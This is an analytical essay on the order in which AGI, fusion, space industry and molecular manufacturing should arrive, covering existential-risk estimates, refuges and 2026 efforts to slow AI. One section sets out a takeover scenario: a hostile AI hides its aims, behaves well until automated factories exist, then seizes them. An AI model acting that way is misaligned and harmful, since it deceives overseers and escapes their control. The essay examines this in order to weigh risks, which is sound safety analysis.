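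The answer also depends on whose interests count. People who care mainly about those alive today have an extra reason to want superintelligence early, because it might cure ageing in time to save them. *Superintelligence 27* points out that this reason weakens as the prospects for longer life without superintelligence improve. People who can reasonably hope to live for centuries would lose those years too in an existential catastrophe.

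The comparison also assumes that people will build superintelligence in either case. In the starting example, nanotechnology first would be the safer order if a world that survived nanotechnology had more than about a 36 percent chance of never building superintelligence. A chance that high seems hard to justify, since every country and company would have to hold back forever. Bostrom's definition would also count some versions of such a future as existential disasters.

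### Why the argument does not apply to fusion

The case for meeting AI before another technology depends on that technology being dangerous. For fusion, n is close to zero, because fusion power plants could not copy themselves and an accident at one would not threaten humanity. They could add somewhat to the danger of nuclear weapons, since their neutrons could be used to make weapons material, but states already have other ways to get it.

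If n is zero, AI first gives a survival chance of 1 − a and fusion first gives 1 − b, so the order matters only if it changes the risk from AI. Even if n were 0.1 percent, fusion first would be better if it lowered the risk from AI from 20 percent to 19.93 percent. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives no reason to delay fusion until after AI. Cheap fusion power could raise b by speeding up AI too much, but fusion is unlikely to supply much of AI's electricity before the 2040s.

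Cheap launch is similar, though rockets also have military uses. The case for developing AI first would be stronger for a fast-growing lunar industry, which could give one country a lasting lead, but AI is likely to come before such an industry anyway.

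## The case for having the other technologies first

Some arguments favour developing molecular manufacturing, abundant energy or a large space industry before AGI, though they do not all favour the same technology. A settlement on Mars might shelter survivors but could not stop a dangerous AI project, whereas a molecular factory might help with both tasks. Fusion would help with neither, so the case for having it first has to rest on the extra time before AGI or on the benefits of abundant energy.

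### More time before AGI

If AGI arrived later, researchers would have more time to make it safe and governments would have more time to build institutions. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point.

McAleese compared this with estimates from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. By Ord's estimates, natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add about 0.003 percent a year. Engineered pandemics and other new dangers apart from AI add about 8 percent over the century, or less than 0.1 percent a year if spread evenly. A year's delay would then remove more than ten times as much risk as it added. McAleese calls his own guess very uncertain.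 The new dangers would also probably be concentrated in certain periods, such as just after the first molecular factory is built.

This benefit comes entirely from the delay. If fusion supplies a tenth of the world's electricity before AGI exists, AGI must arrive after about 2053. Researchers would then have 21 more years than if AGI arrived in 2032, and at McAleese's rate the risk would be 21 points lower. The same delay would lower the risk just as much if nobody built a fusion plant. Cheap molecular computers would bring AGI closer, so developing them first might even reduce the time available.

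The extra years might also be worth less than McAleese's rate suggests. He points out that safety research becomes more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can experiment on the kind of system that developers will use. If AGI came late because it needed an idea nobody had thought of, researchers would spend much of the delay studying the wrong systems. A deliberate pause, with nearly general AI available to study, would probably be worth more per year.

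The physical technologies could still help people delay AGI. McAleese suggests that a world suffering from severe climate change might be too desperate to hold back a risky technology that could help. Early fusion or very cheap solar power would ease that pressure, but the commercial and military reasons to build AGI quickly would remain.

### Whether abundance would make rivals cooperate

Companies or countries racing to build AGI may neglect safety because they expect to lose a great deal if a rival wins. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that cooperating would then be a safer way to become better off than fighting over the resources. The title refers to Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

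A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose two equal countries each value every tenfold increase in resources equally. If they fight, the winner takes everything and the loser keeps a tenth of what it has today. If neither expects growth, a country gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 77 percent. If both expect a thousandfold increase that they could share equally, that chance has to be above 93 percent. Half of the larger total is worth nearly as much to a country as all of it, and a country that loses the fight also misses out on the growth.

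The result depends on what the countries want. If each cares only about being ahead of the other, making both a thousand times richer changes nothing, since only one can be ahead. Military power is similar, because giving both sides a thousand times as many weapons makes neither safer. An essay in Drexler's newsletter, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict. The race to build AGI is largely a contest for military and commercial advantage, the kind of rivalry that abundance does least to reduce.

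Umbrello and Baum add that new wealth could make some conflicts worse. Rival factions might use it to fight where government is weak, and an authoritarian state might use it to oppress people. The wealth might also go to a few owners while other people lose their jobs. They still expect a moderate benefit overall if governments manage the change well.

Drexler's argument also gives little support to any particular order. In the newsletter essay, AI itself supplies the new productive capacity, and incentives change because people foresee this. Rivals could therefore make an agreement before AGI without first building molecular factories or mines on the Moon. Peterson and colleagues, who worry that AGI will make human skills nearly worthless while owners of capital become very rich, suggest one possible agreement that would gradually give people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.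 Countries could start negotiating those rights without better rockets than today's, though a right to an asteroid would be hard to sell or enforce until somebody could reach it.

### Settlements as refuges

A self-sufficient settlement in space could keep humanity alive if a catastrophe made Earth uninhabitable. It would help against a large asteroid or a supervolcano, and against a nuclear war as long as nobody attacked the settlement. A pandemic might not reach a settlement on Mars, because the months-long flight would act as a quarantine.

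A colony would not need to be fully independent to be useful in some of these disasters. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a colony would still be useful if its people could outlast a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic and then return to Earth. A settlement with ten years of spare parts might manage that. But according to *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), which proposes storing civilisation's knowledge on the Moon, settlers would also need spacecraft, energy, manufacturing and critical resources to begin a recovery.

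By Ord's estimates, a refuge that failed against AI would leave the largest single existential risk untouched. He puts the risk per century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. Engineered pandemics therefore account for most of the risk that such a refuge could remove.

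More settlements would not solve this problem. Let q be the chance that any one world is lost for reasons of its own, k the number of worlds, and c the chance of a catastrophe that reaches all of them. The chance of losing everything is:

c + (1 − c) × q^k

If q is 10 percent and c is 5 percent, humanity on Earth alone has a 14.5 percent chance of being destroyed. Two additional independent settlements would reduce that chance to 5.1 percent, but a hundred more would not bring it below 5 percent.

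In a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Ord writes that the risk from unaligned AGI is "almost completely correlated" across planets. The essay gives a more hopeful view, because an AI that spread by radio would need somebody to receive it, and some settlers might cut off all contact for fear of this. They could use their own AI to block messages.

One commenter replied that the AI would not need a receiver, because sending an automated weapon is far easier than sending a colony. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement in a sealed habitat would be easier to destroy than people on Earth. The essayist answered that defenders would have time to see an attack coming, and that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers. The commenter's case seems stronger. An AI that wanted all available matter and energy would eventually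 reach the settlements even if it had no hostility toward the people there, and a ten-year journey gives little protection against an AI that can keep improving its weapons during that time.

Settlers who refused all contact would also be unable to import replacement chips. A small settlement could do without imports only if it had machines close to AGI, and it would then face a version of the same danger itself.

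Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind apparently made a similar point to Elon Musk. The investor Peter Thiel told The New York Times that Hassabis had told Musk his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars, and that Musk "went quiet" (UnHerd, 2025). The story is second-hand, but the objection would be a good one whoever made it.

Space industry might also reduce the danger from AI by providing a distant place to do risky research. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* suggests building computers far from Earth for this purpose, but calls it an incomplete solution. Distance would make an accident with robots easier to contain. But researchers would need some communication link to learn anything from their experiments, and an AI could use it to send persuasive messages or harmful software to Earth.

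Settlements might also create new conflicts. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, quoted in the forum essay, compares a settled solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which considers migration to other stars, argues that people can predict astronomical disasters but not how separate civilisations will develop, and concludes that they would do better to move as one civilisation than to scatter. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* rejects a similar warning by Phil Torres as largely flawed, and argues that delaying settlement because of such fears is the greater danger. Wars between distant planets are too remote a possibility to determine which technology should come first this century.

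Even people who want refuges in space may prefer to have AI first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI would carry life beyond Earth, because machines can hibernate, repair themselves and make space expansion much easier. If they are right, waiting for settlements before building AGI would also delay the settlements.

### Monitoring and stopping AI projects

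The first owner of molecular manufacturing might be able to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. The owner's factories could make millions of tiny sensors to watch laboratories around the world, and the owner could sabotage laboratories that broke the rules. Umbrello and Baum consider the monitoring and think early nanotechnology might reduce AI risk if governments used it to find every group developing AI and check its safety precautions. They warn, though, that such surveillance could threaten privacy and damage international relations.

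The owner would have to act before its rivals had molecular factories too, because those rivals could then hide very powerful computers. Better sensors might find them, but nobody knows whether detection or concealment would prove more effective. The first owner would also have the world's cheapest computers, and so the best opportunity to build AGI. This form of control therefore assumes that the owner would use its lead to stop others from building AGI and would then choose not to build it itself.

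It also assumes that the owner could be trusted with the rest of its power. Umbrello and Baum describe a scenario in which a government makes millions of hidden surveillance devices for foreign intelligence and later turns them on its own citizens. In the worst case, an oppressive world government would have no competitors and could last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan thought this unlikely as long as enough other countries also had the technology. But if those countries had it, the first owner could no longer stop their AI projects by force.

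Peterson and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a decentralised network of automatic monitors that watch one another. The monitors would reveal nothing to anyone unless they detected an activity that everyone had agreed to forbid. A partial precedent is ThinThread, a US National Security Agency programme that encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

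Peterson and colleagues want all countries to switch on their network at the same time. Since engineers could design molecular machines before anyone could build them, countries would have time to agree on an open design. But one country might finish first and attack before the others were ready, and fear of this would give every country a reason to strike early. Peterson and colleagues admit they see no simple answer to this problem. Any attempt to control AI through molecular manufacturing would therefore have to get through a dangerous arms race first.

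### Less destructive weapons

Molecular manufacturing might make the world safer by making nuclear weapons obsolete. Umbrello and Baum point out that most states have been moving towards precise weapons with small explosions, which achieve military aims with fewer deaths. These weapons are expensive, but if molecular manufacturing made them cheap, the United States and Russia might rely on them for deterrence and give up their nuclear arms. A failure of deterrence would then no longer risk nuclear winter.

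However, states may be more willing to use precise weapons than nuclear ones, and many people think fear of nuclear weapons has helped prevent another world war. Cheap precision weapons could also threaten the missiles and submarines that let a nuclear power retaliate. A country that feared losing them might build more nuclear weapons or keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. Disarmament would depend on whether states trusted the new weapons to deter an attack, and being able to manufacture them would not create that trust.

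In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin finds it very plausible that nanotechnology would replace today's worst weapons with safer ones, and equally so that it would lead to worse ones. He does not know whether it would be good or bad overall. He tentatively opposes speeding it up, because faster progress might be hard to reverse and waiting could give people more information.

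The possible benefit is also small if measured by existential risk alone. By Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war, eliminating every nuclear weapon would reduce existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point over a century. It would still be a great achievement, since a nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending humanity. But if molecular manufacturing had a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that added risk would be ten times as large as the reduction.

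### A hostile AI with the factories already built

The most serious objection to having the other technologies first is that a hostile AI could use them. An AI that arrived today would depend on people for electricity, replacement chips and repairs. If it killed or disabled them, its computers would soon fail. It would have to hide its aims, bargain with people or control them until it had machines that could do their work, which would take time and might expose it.

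An AI that arrived after automated factories could use them immediately. With molecular manufacturing, it could make weapons, robots and computers from just a design file. A lunar industry that repaired itself would give it a base where nobody on Earth could cut the power. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Umbrello and Baum quote, makes a closely related argument. He thinks a very sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely, but that it becomes more likely as the technologies around AI advance. He therefore wants advanced AGI as soon as possible relative to nanotechnology and 3D printing.

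The lost time could greatly increase a hostile AI's chance of success. Suppose people have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering and stopping the AI while it still depends on them. If it needs five years to become independent, it has a 17 percent chance of doing so before it is stopped. If the factories already exist and it needs only six months, its chance is 84 percent. In the survival formula for the two orders, this would make b, the risk from an AI that comes second, much higher than a.

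However, a richer world could also defend itself better. It could pay for more safety research, build better sensors and develop vaccines faster, and its factories could replace whatever an attacker destroyed. In the example, though, defences would have to raise the annual chance of stopping the AI from 30 to about 97 percent to make up for having only six months.

Many of the defences would also run on computers that the AI might take over. Peterson and colleagues argue that a world cannot be safe from AGI unless it is already safe from cyberattack, because any system that enforces rules depends on the security of the computers it runs on. They say engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but few companies use them because trillions of dollars' worth of software already runs on insecure foundations. Their best example of secure software is seL4, the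 core of an operating system. It withstood a full test attack and has a mathematical proof of its security, though the proof assumes that the hardware works as described.

More wealth alone would therefore not make the world safer from AI. A richer world might well be safer if people rebuilt their software before automating their factories. But so far they have mostly automated first, and if that continued, each new factory would be another thing a hostile AI could seize.

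The objection is also limited because, if AGI comes first, people will probably use it to build automated industry within several years, and a patient AI could behave well until they had finished. Developing AGI first would then give people a temporary period in which they could still test the AI and switch it off, which would help only if they used it.

How much the existing factories matter also depends on how capable the AI is. A superintelligence that could invent molecular machines in a week, as Yudkowsky imagined, would gain little from having them already built. An AI only somewhat better than people would gain a great deal, and early AGI may well be like this. Fusion plants and reusable rockets would help such an AI much less, since they need human crews and suppliers. The objection is therefore strong for molecular manufacturing and self-repairing space industry, but weak for fusion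 or cheap launch.

### Umbrello and Baum's assessment

Umbrello and Baum tried to weigh all the effects of molecular manufacturing together. They define its total value as a sum of seven terms, one for each sector and one for anything they have missed:

| Sector | Their judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Moderately positive | Cheap goods, though people who are already rich gain less from them |
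| Environment | Very positive | Cheaper solar power, cleaner factories and removal of carbon dioxide |
| Military affairs | Tentatively positive | Nuclear disarmament, set against terrorists and rogue states |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | Better security, set against oppression |
| AI | Negative, possibly very | Faster computers leave less time to train AI to behave well |
| Space travel | Very positive but less urgent | Lighter, cheaper and tougher equipment |
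| Other effects | Unknown | They consider gray goo too unlikely to matter much |

They tentatively conclude that molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm, mainly because it could nearly solve climate change. They do not quantify any of the benefits or harms, and they say the conclusion could reverse if the danger from AI or rogue actors turned out to be relatively large.

On Ord's figures, it might well reverse. He puts the existential risk from AI at about a hundred times that from climate change. If molecular manufacturing raised the AI risk by a hundredth, from 10 to 10.1 percent, this would cancel the benefit of eliminating the existential risk from climate change. The environmental benefit has also shrunk since 2018, when they wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Solar panels have since become one of the cheapest sources of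 new electricity without molecular manufacturing.

Umbrello and Baum also criticise Bostrom's preference for AI first, saying it presupposes that nanotechnology would be harmful overall without AI to guide it. That seems mistaken, because Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that nanotechnology carries some existential risk which AI could reduce. This could be true even of a technology that did far more good than harm. Their assessment is more useful for working out what people would lose by waiting. If AGI arrived in the 2030s and molecular manufacturing followed within fifteen years, people would lose perhaps a few decades of its benefits at most, and probably much less, since molecular manufacturing is unlikely to arrive before AGI anyway.

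## Whether anyone can change the order

Which order is safer matters in practice only if somebody can change the order. One rich donor could probably speed up the development of molecular manufacturing, but delaying AGI by even two years would require cooperation from most of the leading companies and the governments that back them.

### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, because he thought bans would fail where they mattered most. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough even if some people break it, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He wanted countries to deploy defences against molecular weapons before many independent powers could build such weapons. In biology, he wanted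 researchers to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay work on the agents used in weapons. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it.

Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned this into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They look for technologies that reduce the risk from another. Some make the risky technology safer, such as better monitoring of AI models. Others limit the damage. Secure software, for example, would do this if an AI tried to seize a factory. Still others are substitutes that provide the same benefit with less danger. Cheap solar panels already offer much of the climate benefit that Umbrello and Baum hoped to get from molecular manufacturing, so there is less reason to hurry it.

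Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a similar idea as "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack without concentrating power. In January 2025 he added a fallback. Large AI computers would need regular approval from international bodies to keep running, so that governments could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This would work only while a few companies made all the chips. Anyone with an unrestricted molecular factory could make computers that ran without approval.

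### Whether difficulty and profit fix the order

One objection is that easy and profitable technologies come early and hard ones late, whatever anyone prefers. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence* (2014), may seem to support this. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

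But the conjecture is about whether a capability arrives, not when, so two technologies can both be inevitable and still come in either order. If the conjecture is true, it counts against plans to prevent AGI forever but not against plans to delay it.

Difficulty and profit explain most of AI's present lead, but past decisions have mattered too. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative spent nothing on Drexler's proposal. One percent of every billion dollars in its budget would have been $10 million, the low end of Snodin's guess for annual spending on advanced nanotechnology. Fission had working reactors and paying customers, but its growth almost stopped around 1990, after costs rose and much of the public turned against it.

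A better objection is that people may be unable to change when one technology arrives without changing when another does. Bostrom called this technology coupling. Molecular computers would bring AGI closer, so someone who sped up molecular manufacturing to gain decades of experience with it before AGI might get only a few years.

### Speeding, slowing and stopping

The number of people who have to cooperate depends on whether they want to speed up a technology, slow it or stop it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few determined people with enough money and talent can speed one up. Slowing it takes most of the people able to develop it, because the rest will carry on. Stopping it takes nearly all of them, since one group that refuses can still develop it.

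- **Molecular manufacturing.** A company that prints banknotes bought one of the leading projects in 2017, which shows how few people it takes to speed this technology up. So few groups work on it that two or three funders could also slow it today. They would lose that power if results started to attract investors or armies.
- **Fusion.** Individual investors can speed it up, and several have. Slowing it worldwide would require agreement among the ITER partners and many private companies, and hardly anyone has a reason to want that.
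- **Space.** SpaceX brought cheap launch forward largely by itself. Because its competitors are several years behind, American regulators could also delay very cheap launch without anybody else's help. Lunar industry has no large commercial market yet, so governments can delay it just by not paying for it.
- **AI.** So many companies are already spending heavily that one more would add little speed. Slowing AI takes the leading American companies and, before long, the Chinese ones. Governments have some extra leverage because so few suppliers make advanced chips.

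Yudkowsky's distinction therefore depends on how concentrated a technology's development is. Development is easiest to slow when one group is far ahead or few people are working on it, and neither is true of AI any longer.

### Where extra money could move a date

The amounts now spent on each technology differ enormously. The figures below are round numbers, and the one for nanotechnology is a guess from 2022 in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*:

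| Area | Yearly spending | What an extra $1 billion a year would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $500 billion or more | 0.2 percent or less |
| Space, using NASA's budget as a yardstick | $25 billion | 4 percent |
| Private fusion companies | $3 billion | A third |
| Work aimed at advanced nanotechnology | $10–100 million | 10 to 100 times present spending |

Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of spending, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. An extra billion dollars a year would then bring AGI about two days closer if it is six years away, and a fusion plant almost a year closer if it is seven years away. NASA spends little of its budget on lunar manufacturing, so a billion dollars spent only on that could do much more than the table suggests.

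For nanotechnology, raising spending from $50 million to $1.05 billion would make progress 4.6 times as fast, cutting the wait from 84 years to 18 and putting molecular manufacturing in the mid-2040s, if it is possible at all. This estimate is far too optimistic, because the field has few trained people and many steps must be done in sequence. If speed rose only with the fifth root of spending, the wait would still be 46 years. Even so, the same money would not move any other date in this comparison as far.

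Snodin opposes using that leverage, because the effects could be very good or very bad and people can learn more before deciding. Faster progress may also be hard to undo, since visible results attract more researchers, who keep the pace up. He thinks even hype about the technology, particularly about its military uses, could do harm, as could studies that map out the technical route.

The ease of speeding up nanotechnology is a danger, because the most optimistic funder can decide for everyone. If ten independent funders each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that faster nanotechnology would be good, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one acted on the mistake. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and Snodin asks researchers to keep it in mind. He is unsure how harmful acceleration would be, and accepts that people may one day find good reason to want it.

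### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

Some of the people building AI now want to build it more slowly. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, linked to it in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but that now even "an extra year or two" spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

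Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies may not be able to agree on a pace by themselves. According to UA.News' Chinese-language report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (2026), a joint slowdown by competitors might count as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

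The US government refused to help slow AI development. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Garekar, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), attributes the refusal to rivalry with China. With Congress divided, she thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident.

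That had changed only a little by early December. On 20 November Trump said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "some joint guardrails" but gave no specifics, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). On 3 December his officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set for hiring auditors and putting internal controls in place. None of the listed commitments limits the pace of development.

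The companies went further on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

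Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining will probably not delay AGI by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stops, a competitor can take the lead. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up within about a year. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller research projects, which UA.News reports will recover part of the lost time.

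Anthropic's staff transfers may matter more than the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow, including people who led capabilities work. This is differential technological development within one company, which Anthropic can pursue without anyone else's consent.

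In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to develop AI more slowly. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely.

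Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this makes others race too. That describes Anthropic's position fairly, but a company that dropped out would lose most of its influence over the other companies.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for relaxing those limits as safety improves. A limit set above human ability would not delay AGI, but it might delay molecular manufacturing if building a molecular factory quickly requires an AI far beyond human ability.

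### How long a delay would have to be

Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032. The table shows roughly how far people would have to push that date back for it to match the expected date of each other technology:

| Technology | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| Fully reusable heavy rocket in regular service | None |
| First fusion plant selling net electricity | 1 to 4 years |
| Affordable power from orbit | About 20 years or more |
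| Fusion at a tenth of world electricity | 21 to 31 years or more |
| Lunar industry that makes most of its own equipment | Several decades |
| Cheap, fast molecular manufacturing | 78 years, if it is possible |
| Settlement that can survive without Earth | Unknown |

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could therefore change the order only for the first fusion plant. If the plant's median date is 2033, a two-year delay to AGI would raise the plant's chance of coming first from 42 to about 52 percent. By the simple formula used earlier for the two dates, molecular manufacturing's chance would rise from about 3 to about 4 percent. Even if the whole industry copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the fusion plant's chance would rise by less than one percentage point.

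Compulsory waiting periods could delay AGI for longer. Suppose companies produce a better model every six months and would otherwise use each one immediately to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen every cycle by 8 percent, adding five or six months to a six-year path to AGI. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add two to three years. These estimates are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The estimates also assume that every leading company, including those in China, would obey the rule.

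A long delay to AGI might also slow the technologies that are meant to arrive first. Fusion researchers already use AI to control plasmas, AI companies have agreed to buy fusion power, and plans for lunar industry depend on better robots. If a pause stopped general models from improving for 20 years, fusion and lunar industry would probably take longer, so AGI would have to be delayed for longer than the table suggests. Governments could avoid some of this slowdown by letting researchers keep using existing models and develop narrow scientific ones.
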